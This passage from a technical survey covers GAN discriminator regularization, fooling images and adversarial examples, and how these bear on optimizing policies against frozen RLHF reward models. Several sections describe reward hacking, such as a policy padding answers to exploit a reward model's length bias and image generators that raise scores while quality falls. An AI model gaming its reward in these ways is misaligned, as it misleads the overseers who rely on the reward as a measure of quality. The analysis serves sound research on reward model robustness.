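The usual replacement loss, in which the generator maximizes $\log D$, keeps the gradient large but has other problems. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, against an ideal discriminator, each step follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$, where $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ the generator's. Because of the minus sign, part of the update pushes the generator away from the data, and the KL term penalizes the generator only slightly for leaving out part of the data's variety. They also proved that if the discriminator differs from the ideal one by independent random noise,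 the updates have infinite variance. They concede that this noise assumption is too strong, but in their experiments the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator trained, and the resulting updates made the images worse.

One fix is to add random noise to the real and generated images, which thickens both surfaces until they overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou warn against training the discriminator on noisy images while using clean ones in the generator's update. Clean images make up a vanishingly small part of the discriminator's training data, so its errors on them barely affect its loss. But the generator is optimized on exactly those images, so it can get high scores for meaningless samples. Arjovsky and Bottou therefore recommend adding noise in the generator's update as well.

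### A distance that still gives a direction

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) has the discriminator estimate the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. In the paper's example, the real data lie on one vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line a distance $\theta$ away. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks smoothly as the lines approach. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ until the lines touch and then drops to zero, so its gradient never points the generator towards the data.

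Searching over all ways of moving probability is impractical, but a theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives the same number as a search over critics:

$$W(p,q) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]$$

The Lipschitz condition $\|f\|_L \le 1$ means that $|f(x)-f(x')|$ never exceeds the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Without it the maximum would be infinite, because a critic could widen the gap between its average scores for real and generated points by scaling up all its scores. If every real point is at 0 and every generated point is at 3, the best allowed critic scores the real points 3 higher, which is the distance between them. Its score falls at a steady rate from the real points to the generated ones, so a generated point anywhere between them gets a usable gradient.

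Training this critic more helps, so Arjovsky and colleagues ran five critic steps for every generator step and recommended training the critic to its optimum. To keep its slope bounded, they clipped every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each critic step. Clipping guarantees some Lipschitz bound $K$ that depends on the network, and having a bound of $K$ instead of 1 only multiplies the distance by $K$. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", because the weights take a long time to reach their limits if the range is wide, and gradients vanish in deep networks if it is narrow.

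"Wasserstein GAN" claims that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse is the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator. The protection therefore comes from retraining the critic, so a frozen Wasserstein critic doesn't provide it.

### Penalizing the slope or normalizing the weights

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. The critic $D$ minimizes

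$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim q}[D(\tilde x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[D(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\| - 1)^2\big]$$

The last term penalizes the critic wherever its slope differs from 1. To choose the points $\hat x$, the algorithm pairs a real image with a generated one and picks a random point on the straight line between them. The target is 1 because the optimal Wasserstein critic has a slope of 1 along the lines that join each generated point to its matching real point. Using random pairs instead of matched ones is an approximation, which Gulrajani and colleagues justify by its results. They used $\lambda = 10$ throughout.

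Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipping pushed the critic's weights to the two ends of the allowed range, and the critic learned very simple functions that missed much of the data's structure. In a 12-layer network, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at every clipping range they tried. They also trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet photographs, once with the gradient penalty and once with the standard GAN loss. If an Inception Score above 5 counts as success, 147 architectures succeeded only with the penalty, 42 with both methods, 11 with neither, and none with only the standard loss. They chose the set of architectures to show where their method works, so these proportions don't describe GANs in general.

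A Lipschitz bound forbids only slopes above 1, so *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) argues for a one-sided penalty, $(\max\{0, \|\nabla D(\hat x)\|-1\})^2$, which leaves smaller slopes unpenalized. It reports more stable training and less sensitivity to $\lambda$. In a comparison by Gulrajani and colleagues, the two-sided version won 100 trials and the one-sided version 77, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both versions have a more basic limitation, which *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out. The penalty acts only at points sampled during training, and a finite run leaves large regions unchecked.

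Spectral normalization, introduced by Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, bounds the slope through the weights instead. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most $\sigma(W)$, the matrix's largest singular value. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, stretch distances by at most 1. Stretching factors multiply from layer to layer, so a network $f$ with weight matrices $W^1,\dots,W^{L+1}$ satisfies

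$$\|f\|_L \le \prod_{l=1}^{L+1} \sigma(W^l)$$

Three layers with largest singular values of 2, 3 and 0.5 can together stretch a distance by at most a factor of 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value makes every factor 1, so the whole network has a Lipschitz bound of 1.

Computing singular values exactly at every step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate the largest one by power iteration:

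1. Start with a random vector $u$.
2. Compute $W^{\mathsf T}u$ and scale it to length 1, giving $v$.
3. Compute $Wv$ and scale it to length 1, giving a new $u$.
4. Estimate $\sigma(W)$ as $u^{\mathsf T}Wv$.

Each multiplication increases the vector's component along the direction that $W$ stretches most, relative to its other components. If the largest singular value is 3 and the next is 1, the ratio of the first component to the second triples each time. The weights change little between training steps, so the algorithm can store $u$ at one step, reuse it at the next, and run only one round per step.

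This bound holds for every input, including images unlike anything in training. A gradient penalty depends on where the generator's images currently are, and Miyato and colleagues observed that high learning rates could destabilize it for this reason. Spectral normalization also takes less computation, since the penalty needs an extra forward and backward pass through the critic. It leaves each layer's smaller singular values free, so the critic can keep using many features of an image, whereas clipping tends to concentrate it on a few. The bound can be loose, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, so the critic's true slope may be well below 1.

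Limiting the slope also makes the discriminator less accurate. The ideal discriminator's raw score is $\log p(x) - \log q(x)$, and Miyato and colleagues note that its slope can be unbounded, for instance where either density approaches zero. A slope-limited discriminator can't reproduce the density ratio there. GAN developers accept this error because the generator needs a usable gradient more than an exact ratio, and because later updates keep correcting the score.

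### The Dirac-GAN

Even when the discriminator has a useful slope, the generator can cycle instead of converging. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed this in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with the Dirac-GAN, whose generator and discriminator have one parameter each. All the real data are at 0. The generator always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator's raw score for a point $x$ is $\psi x$. The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

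Take the original minimax loss, a step size $h$, and the convention that a high score means "real" (Mescheder and colleagues use the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the result). When both sides update at once, the equations are

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + h\,g_k\,\psi_k, \qquad \psi_{k+1} = \psi_k - h\,g_k\,\theta_k$$

where $g_k = \sigma(\psi_k\theta_k)$ is the discriminator's probability that the generated point is real, with $\sigma$ now the logistic function. Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data. The discriminator tilts downwards to the right, and the generator moves left. The tilt keeps increasing for as long as the generator is on the right, so it is steepest at the moment the generator arrives at 0. The generator overshoots, the discriminator starts tilting the other way, and the same thing happens in reverse.

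To see that the pair never settles, square both equations and add them. The cross terms cancel, leaving

$$\theta_{k+1}^2+\psi_{k+1}^2 = (1+h^2g_k^2)\,(\theta_k^2+\psi_k^2)$$

The distance from the equilibrium grows at every step, whatever the step size. Near the equilibrium $g_k$ is about one half, so with $h = 0.1$ a full circle takes about 126 steps and ends about 17% further out. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair stays on a circle of constant radius. Mescheder and colleagues found that alternating updates also produce stable cycles. With the $\log D$ loss, training with infinitely small steps converges, but extremely slowly.

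The trouble is that nothing flattens the discriminator. Even if the generator starts exactly on the data, a discriminator with any tilt pushes it off. Mescheder and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty on the discriminator's slope at real data points, with zero as its target:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

In the Dirac-GAN this is $\gamma\psi^2/2$, and the discriminator's update becomes

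$$\psi_{k+1} = \psi_k - h\,(g_k\theta_k + \gamma\psi_k)$$

With infinitely small steps, $\tfrac12(\theta^2+\psi^2)$ now changes at the rate $-\gamma\psi^2$, so the distance shrinks whenever the discriminator has any tilt. Near the equilibrium these are the equations of a weight on a spring, with $\theta$ as its position, $\psi$ as its velocity and $\gamma$ as friction. The eigenvalues, which determine how fast the motion rotates and decays, are

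$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}$$

Without the penalty, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so the pair circles the equilibrium without getting closer. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $h = 0.1$, each circle reduces the pair's distance from the equilibrium to about a third of what it was. At $\gamma = 1$, the rotation disappears.

A Lipschitz bound alone doesn't supply this friction. The best Wasserstein critic for the Dirac-GAN has a slope of 1 towards the data, and its direction flips abruptly when the generator crosses 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of critic steps per generator update generally doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN, although training the critic to its optimum before each update might fix this. The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues doesn't fix it either, because it pushes the size of the critic's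 slope towards 1 even after the generator has reached the data. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty still works well in practice and leave the explanation to future research.

For general GANs, they proved that training with $R_1$ converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. The proof assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from that match. It doesn't cover training from a random start. In their experiments with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, training soon collapsed without a penalty but stayed stable with $R_1$. In later experiments with the large BigGAN model, however, $R_1$ reduced image quality.

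### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combined this theory with a different loss. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, which scores each generated image against a real one. With high scores for real images, the objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log\sigma\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator's loss here is the one used to train a reward model on human comparisons, with the real image always as the preferred response. In a GAN, though, the other image in each pair is always a fresh sample from the current generator.

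The relativistic loss compares each generated image with a particular real one, which is meant to keep the generator from losing variety. Under the standard loss, one boundary may separate all the real images from all the generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving all its images just across that boundary at a single place. The paired comparison keeps a boundary near every real image. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this loss has no bad local minima that correspond to lost variety. But that doesn't guarantee that gradient steps will reach a good solution. In the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic loss gives exactly the same updates as the standard one, so training still goes in circles.

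Huang and colleagues therefore added $R_1$ and its counterpart on generated images,

$$R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

and extended the local convergence proof to the relativistic loss. Either penalty is enough for the proof, but not in practice. They tested the combinations on StackedMNIST, an image dataset with 1,000 equally common varieties.

| Loss | Varieties generated | KL divergence from an even spread |
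|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Standard, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | |
| Standard, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | |

In both failed runs, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images. Huang and colleagues explain that generated images are far from real ones early in training, and that a powerful discriminator can be flat on real images while its output varies wildly elsewhere.

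Huang and colleagues mainly compare R3GAN with StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, on 256×256 photographs of faces. They use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images as represented by a pretrained classifier. Lower is better. R3GAN reached 2.75 and StyleGAN2 3.78. The gap was smaller when both trained on the same 5 million images, at 7.05 against 7.52. Most of the gain came from the architecture. Stripping StyleGAN2 of its special features left an FID of 12.46, the new loss then lowered it only to 11.65, and newer network designs accounted for the rest. Huang and colleagues credit the loss with making training stable enough to change the architecture, which is plausible, but the FID figures don't isolate that effect. They had not yet tested R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet or on large-scale text-to-image generation.

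### What carries over to a frozen reward model

Freezing the critic stops the circling. With $\psi$ fixed in the Dirac-GAN, every update moves $\theta$ in the same direction, so $\theta$ moves towards the data, passes through it and keeps going, and the score rises throughout. $R_1$ has no rotation to damp, and the convergence theorems don't apply because they describe two networks updating together.

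A penalty on the slope before freezing would still change the outcome, as a small extension of the example shows. Let the real data follow a bell curve of variance 1 centered on 0, and let the policy's outputs follow the same curve centered on $\theta$, starting from $\theta = -1$. The reward is the frozen raw score $\psi x$ with $\psi = 0.5$. The KL divergence from the start is $(\theta+1)^2/2$, so the best policy has

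$$\theta = -1 + \frac{\psi}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the policy stops halfway to the data, at $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches them, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it ends at 4, further from the data than it began. If $R_1$ had halved the critic's slope, the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would end at 1.5, the same place it would end if $\beta$ were doubled. A slope limit that shrinks all the scores by the same factor therefore has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. To be useful in addition to that penalty, it must flatten the critic's errors more than it flattens real differences in quality.

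Circling could return if developers retrained the reward model during the run, but human preferences make it less likely. Suppose labelers always prefer outputs closer to 0. A reward model that can represent a peak at 0 would learn it once, and later comparisons would not reverse it. A linear reward model trained only on comparisons from the latest policy would flip its slope each time the policy crossed 0, as the discriminator does. Keeping the old comparisons in the training set would help prevent this.

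The vanishing-gradient argument mostly doesn't apply to RLHF, because the policy trains only on the reward model's scores. A reward model that is flat around each response can still train a policy, as long as different responses get different scores. Text is also discrete, so the points between samples where Gulrajani and colleagues apply their penalty don't correspond to any text. They did, however, train a small GAN on 32-character strings by passing the generator's probabilities for each character to the critic, which makes the points in between meaningful. Its output was full of spelling errors, and they said it was unclear whether the approach would scale beyond a toy model. An RLHF developer could penalize slopes with respect to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network, but most points in that space don't correspond to any token either.

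What could carry over is the bound itself. If $d(y,y')$ is some distance between two responses, a reward model with Lipschitz bound $K$ satisfies

$$|r(y)-r(y')| \le K\,d(y,y')$$

so a small change to a response can't buy a large increase in score. Suppose also that true quality changes by at most $K^*$ per unit of distance, and that the reward model's error on some training response is at most $\epsilon$. Then its error on a response at distance $d$ from that one is at most $\epsilon + (K+K^*)\,d$. This rules out sudden spikes in the score near the training data, which are the errors that a policy could exploit with the least movement. It needs the bound to hold wherever the policy goes, which favors spectral normalization over penalties at sampled points. However, language models contain attention layers, which multiply parts of their input by one another, so normalizing the weight matrices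 alone doesn't cap the slope. Some researchers have tried slope limits on reward models, and only such experiments can show whether the limits help.

The assumption about true quality is doubtful for text. Inserting the single word "not" into a sentence about a drug's safety can turn a good answer into a dangerous one. A reward model whose score can change only slightly per word changed would have to score the two versions almost alike. This is less of a problem for image GANs, because slightly changing a few pixels rarely makes a realistic photograph unrealistic.

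A smooth critic can also be wrong. Gulrajani and colleagues trained large Wasserstein critics on only 1,000 handwritten digits, and the critics overfitted with both clipping and the gradient penalty. In RLHF, a slope limit would barely reduce a reward model's mistaken preference for long answers. If the model overrates length by 0.02 points per word, each word adds little, but 100 unnecessary words add 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that labelers will prefer the padded answer is then 88%.

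## Experiments on fixed image classifiers: fooling images

An image classifier takes an image and outputs a probability, called its confidence, for each category in its training data. Its weights stay fixed after training, so searching for images that raise one of these confidences means optimizing against a frozen critic. The search has no generator that favors natural-looking images and no penalty for moving far from them, so these experiments come closest to the unpenalized best response to a frozen critic.

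### High confidence in meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, attacked two classifiers. LeNet recognizes the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with an error rate of 0.94%, and AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output:

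1. Keep the best image found so far for each category.
2. Pick one of these images at random and mutate it.
3. Run the new image through the classifier.
4. If its confidence for any category beats that category's record, store it as the new best.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computes each pixel's color from its position. A mutation to the CPPN can change the whole image, and the results tend to have symmetry and repeated motifs. People had already bred recognizable pictures with CPPNs on the website Picbreeder, and the researchers hoped their search would find recognizable images too.

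On MNIST, both the direct and CPPN encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, slightly above the 86.7% that AlexNet gives to real photographs when it classifies them correctly. The direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it found static-like images with at least 99% confidence for 45 categories.

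A third method, gradient ascent, starts from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in a chosen category. Confidence reached 99.99%, again with mostly unrecognizable images. When Nguyen and colleagues also shrank the pixel values and blurred the image at each step, the images became more recognizable and the confidence dropped. With the heaviest blurring, many categories never reached 99%. The images became more recognizable because of what the researchers knew about photographs, since the classifier gave higher confidence to the unblurred versions.

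Many CPPN images contain some features of their category. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The search needs to produce only the features that distinguish a category from the others, so it can leave out the rest of the object. It also repeats those features. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements by hand, the classifier's confidence in many images fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised the score. A policy does much the same thing when it pads its answers to raise a reward model's score.

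### Do the images fool other networks?

A second network could help detect fooling images that exploit only the quirks of the first. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against one network and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks assigned the same category to 64.4% of the images in the ImageNet test and 46.0% in the MNIST test. Both networks reached the 99% confidence threshold on fewer images, 6.1% for ImageNet and 27.3% for MNIST. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on only about one image in five.

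This suggests that averaging several critics should help, but the search can also target the average. When evolution optimized the mean confidence of three different ImageNet networks for 4,000 generations, it found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories. The median confidence was 65.2%.

### Retraining on the images that fooled the network

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could learn to reject fooling images. They added the CPPN images to the dataset as a new category, trained a new network on it, and ran the evolutionary attack again.

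On MNIST, retraining with fooling images as an extra category did not stop the attack. The first round added 6,000 fooling images to the 60,000 digits, and the retrained network classified the next set of fooling images with a median confidence of 97.42%. They repeated the cycle up to a fifteenth network, adding 1,000 new images each time. Fooling images then made up about a quarter of the training set, but the median confidence was 99.15%. The median had fallen to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but both times it rose above 97% in the next round.

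On ImageNet, a single round of retraining reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The new category held 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as a normal category, and without this imbalance retraining did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures to the fooling category, so it had partly learned to detect the visual style of CPPNs. Images in a different style might still have fooled it, but Nguyen and colleagues reported retraining results only for the CPPN encoding.

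This updating is much slower than a GAN's. Each retrained classifier stayed fixed during the attack, which had hundreds or thousands of generations to find new errors. The MNIST result is therefore evidence against relying on occasional retraining when a long search follows, but only weak evidence about continuous updates.

### The same attack on newer classifiers

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer, the architecture that language models also use). They also found that the direct encoding had done poorly on AlexNet mostly because the search had used too few queries. With about 50,000 classifier queries per category instead of 8,000, AlexNet's median confidence in its images rose from 25.89% to 99.91%.

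Their own attack, SPOOF, is simpler still. It starts with a black image, sets one randomly chosen color value of one pixel to a random number, and keeps the change only if the target confidence rises. After 50,000 attempts per category, the median confidence was 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16, with less than 4% of the pixels changed. The means for AlexNet and ResNet-50 were lower, at 75% and 80%, because the attack worked less well on some categories. ViT-B/16, a transformer, was the easiest to fool, and SPOOF reached a median of 95% on it after only about 13,700 queries. SPOOF shows that scores without gradients can be enough to fool a model, and an RLHF policy also receives scores without gradients.

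Gupta and colleagues then retrained each classifier with 10,000 fooling images as an extra category. The table gives the median confidence, in percent, before and after retraining.

| Classifier | CPPN encoding | Direct encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 → 83.97 | 99.91 → 99.72 | 96.85 → 97.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 → 60.05 | 79.51 → 2.60 | 98.02 → 99.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 → 75.42 | 99.49 → 99.95 | 99.61 → 99.99 |

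Only ResNet-50 under the direct encoding became hard to fool. SPOOF had three times as many queries after retraining, so its figures show that the attack still works but not how much retraining slowed it. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which probably explains most of the gap between their AlexNet result for CPPN images and the earlier fall to 11.7%. Retraining that layer can reweight the features the network already computes but can't add new ones. This limit matters for anyone who plans to update a reward model by retraining only its final layer.

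### Adversarial examples

A fooling image can be any image, whereas an adversarial example is a real image changed so slightly that people barely notice, but the classifier gives the wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image $x$ and a wrong category $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier label $x + r$ as $l$. They found one for every image they tried, on every network. For AlexNet the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

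Random changes are far less effective than adversarial ones. Digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51% of the time, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. An optimizer can therefore easily find errors that random testing would almost always miss. Szegedy and colleagues also computed a Lipschitz bound for each of AlexNet's eight layers. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11 and their product is about 790,000, so the network could in principle magnify a change by that much, ignoring the effect of its normalization layers. They noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist. They also suggested penalizing the bounds, years before spectral normalization was introduced.

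Why do such small changes work? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed linearity. Suppose the score is a weighted sum $w^{\mathsf T}x$ of $n$ pixel values. Moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^n |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.01 and each value moves by 0.007, the score changes by 10.5 points. With random signs the changes mostly cancel, and the typical effect is 0.03 points. Neural networks aren't linear, but developers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. For a network, the corresponding attack takes one step:

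$$x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the training loss for the correct label $y$. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The same account also explains fooling images, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, as the frozen linear critic's score did in the Dirac-GAN. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed pure random noise to an MNIST network, it gave more than 50% confidence to some digit in 98.35% of cases. A radial basis function network, whose confidence falls off with distance from learned centers, made no such errors, but such networks generalize poorly. Training the MNIST network on noise also removed these errors, but noise altered by one gradient step could still fool it.

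Goodfellow and colleagues did reduce errors by training on adversarial examples that they continually recomputed against the current network. The error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. This procedure is closer to a GAN's updates than the fooling-image experiments were. However, the test used the same kind of attack as the training, and the network's average confidence on its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

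### Predictive features that people don't use

The linear account has problems. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) trained a linear classifier on two classes of simple images and found no adversarial examples. Moving an image along the gradient until its label changed produced an image that people also put in the other class. So linearity isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples, and it matters whether the classifier's weights line up with differences that people recognize. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are more non-linear in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions. A network is therefore not strictly linear between an image and its adversarial version, though the slopes along the way could still be similar enough for many small effects to add up.

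Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't perceive. With labels $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

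A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it uses both kinds.

To test this, they took each training image, picked a target category at random, changed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that category, and relabeled it as the target. Nearly all of the new labels look wrong to a person. They then trained a fresh classifier on this dataset and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels. It was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. The second classifier could not have learned anything about real images from the small changes if they were meaningless quirks of the first. In a harder version, all images in a category got the same wrong target, so their visible content consistently predicted the wrong label, but the new classifier was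 still 43.7% accurate.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that this doesn't explain every case, because Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features. People can also sometimes recognize the features. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people in one experiment who had to guess which label a computer would choose did well above chance on most of the adversarial images.

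The distinction between useful and robust features matters for reward models. Suppose longer answers usually won in the human comparisons because they contained more information. Length would then be a useful feature, and a reward model that relied on it would do well on new comparisons of the same kind. But a policy can add length without adding information, and then length no longer predicts which answer people would prefer. High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule this out, and collecting more comparisons from the same source wouldn't fix it.

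### Classifiers whose gradients make recognizable images

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the optimization against an adversarially trained classifier, one trained to minimize its loss under the worst small change to each training image. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the chosen category's photographs, then took 60 gradient steps to raise that category's score while staying within a fixed distance of the start. The results are recognizable animals and objects. A frozen critic's gradients can therefore be a useful guide if its training has removed its reliance on features that small changes can flip. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for two normally distributed classes, where robust training can turn the classifier's gradient towards the line between the class averages.

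The starting images already had roughly the right colors and layout, so the results weren't due to the classifier alone. The classifier was also only 45% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 57% for the AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues had fooled. Robustness also doesn't ensure that a classifier has learned the intended concept. One robust horse-and-zebra classifier apparently associated horses with blue sky, and optimizing against it failed to turn zebras into horses.

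Santurkar and colleagues evaluated their images with the Inception Score, which rewards confident predictions from a second, fixed classifier. The images scored 259.0 on ImageNet, against 233.1 for BigGAN, but their Fréchet Inception Distance was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so get confident predictions from the scoring classifier too. A score from a second network is weak evidence of quality if both networks share the same errors. This applies equally to experiments that use a large reward model as the gold reward.

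*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. It reports that this produced better images than steering with an ordinary classifier, so a robust classifier's gradients help even when the generator already favors natural images.

### Image generators against fixed scorers

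Recent work optimizes whole image generators, or their inputs, against fixed reward models. *MIRA* (2025) studies methods that freeze both the diffusion model and the reward model and adjust only the initial noise. These methods often produce oversaturated, high-contrast or unnatural images that score highly, so training the generator on real photographs isn't enough to prevent exploitation. Earlier methods tried to keep the noise close to its starting point, but *MIRA* proves that this doesn't guarantee that the distribution of images stays close to the original. It recommends constraining the images directly, as RLHF's KL penalty does for text.

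*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern when developers fine-tune the generator itself, with the reward rising while people judge the images to be worse. Stopping training early avoids the worst results but doesn't remove the cause. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to scorers that each measure only one aspect of quality, such as visual appeal or agreement with the prompt.

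### How far a penalized policy can search

Nguyen and colleagues thought fooling images exist because a classifier learns only to divide the space of inputs among its categories. The part assigned to each category includes vast regions with no training images, and the classifier's confidence can be high deep inside them. They suggested discounting that confidence when a separate model of the data assigns the input a low probability. RLHF's KL penalty does something similar, using the starting model as the separate model.

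A KL penalty strongly discourages nonsense. Suppose a policy always gives one meaningless 100-token answer, and the starting model assigns each token a probability of one in 1,000. The KL divergence is $100 \log 1000$, or about 691 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts 69 points of reward, when a lead of three is already close to decisive. So the ease of finding fooling images in an unrestricted space of pixels provides little evidence about how often a penalized policy will find reward model errors near fluent text. It is more informative about policies trained with a very weak penalty or none.

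The KL penalty is much smaller for exploits that stay close to ordinary text. If the starting model pads one answer in a hundred and the policy learns to pad every answer, without changing the relative frequencies of the padded answers, the divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.46 points, so padding raises the penalized reward if the reward model scores padded answers half a point too high.

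## Experiments on GAN discriminators that memorize their training data

The classifiers in the fooling-image experiments were accurate on photographs outside their training data, but a search still exploited them easily. By contrast, some GAN discriminators do badly on such photographs, yet generators trained against them make excellent images.

### BigGAN's memorization test

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained GANs on ImageNet at the largest scale anyone had tried. Their model, BigGAN, generates images of a requested category. They judged it partly by Inception Score, which rewards confident classifier predictions and coverage of many categories, but doesn't penalize a model for generating the same image every time within a category. At 128×128 pixels, BigGAN raised the record Inception Score from 52.5 to about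 99, and to 166.5 with a sampling method that gives up some variety.

Scale also made training unstable. Increasing the number of images per training step from 256 to 2,048 raised the baseline model's score from 52.5 to 76.9, but training collapsed after 732,000 steps. The full BigGAN collapsed after about 165,000. In a collapse, image quality falls from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps, so Brock and colleagues reported results from copies of the networks saved just before the collapse.

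The discriminator's loss fell towards zero during training and jumped sharply at the collapse. A loss near zero means the discriminator separates training photographs from generated images almost perfectly, and Brock and colleagues suspected it was memorizing the photographs. They took discriminators that had not yet collapsed and tested them on ImageNet's training photographs and on validation photographs kept out of training. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55% of the validation photographs.

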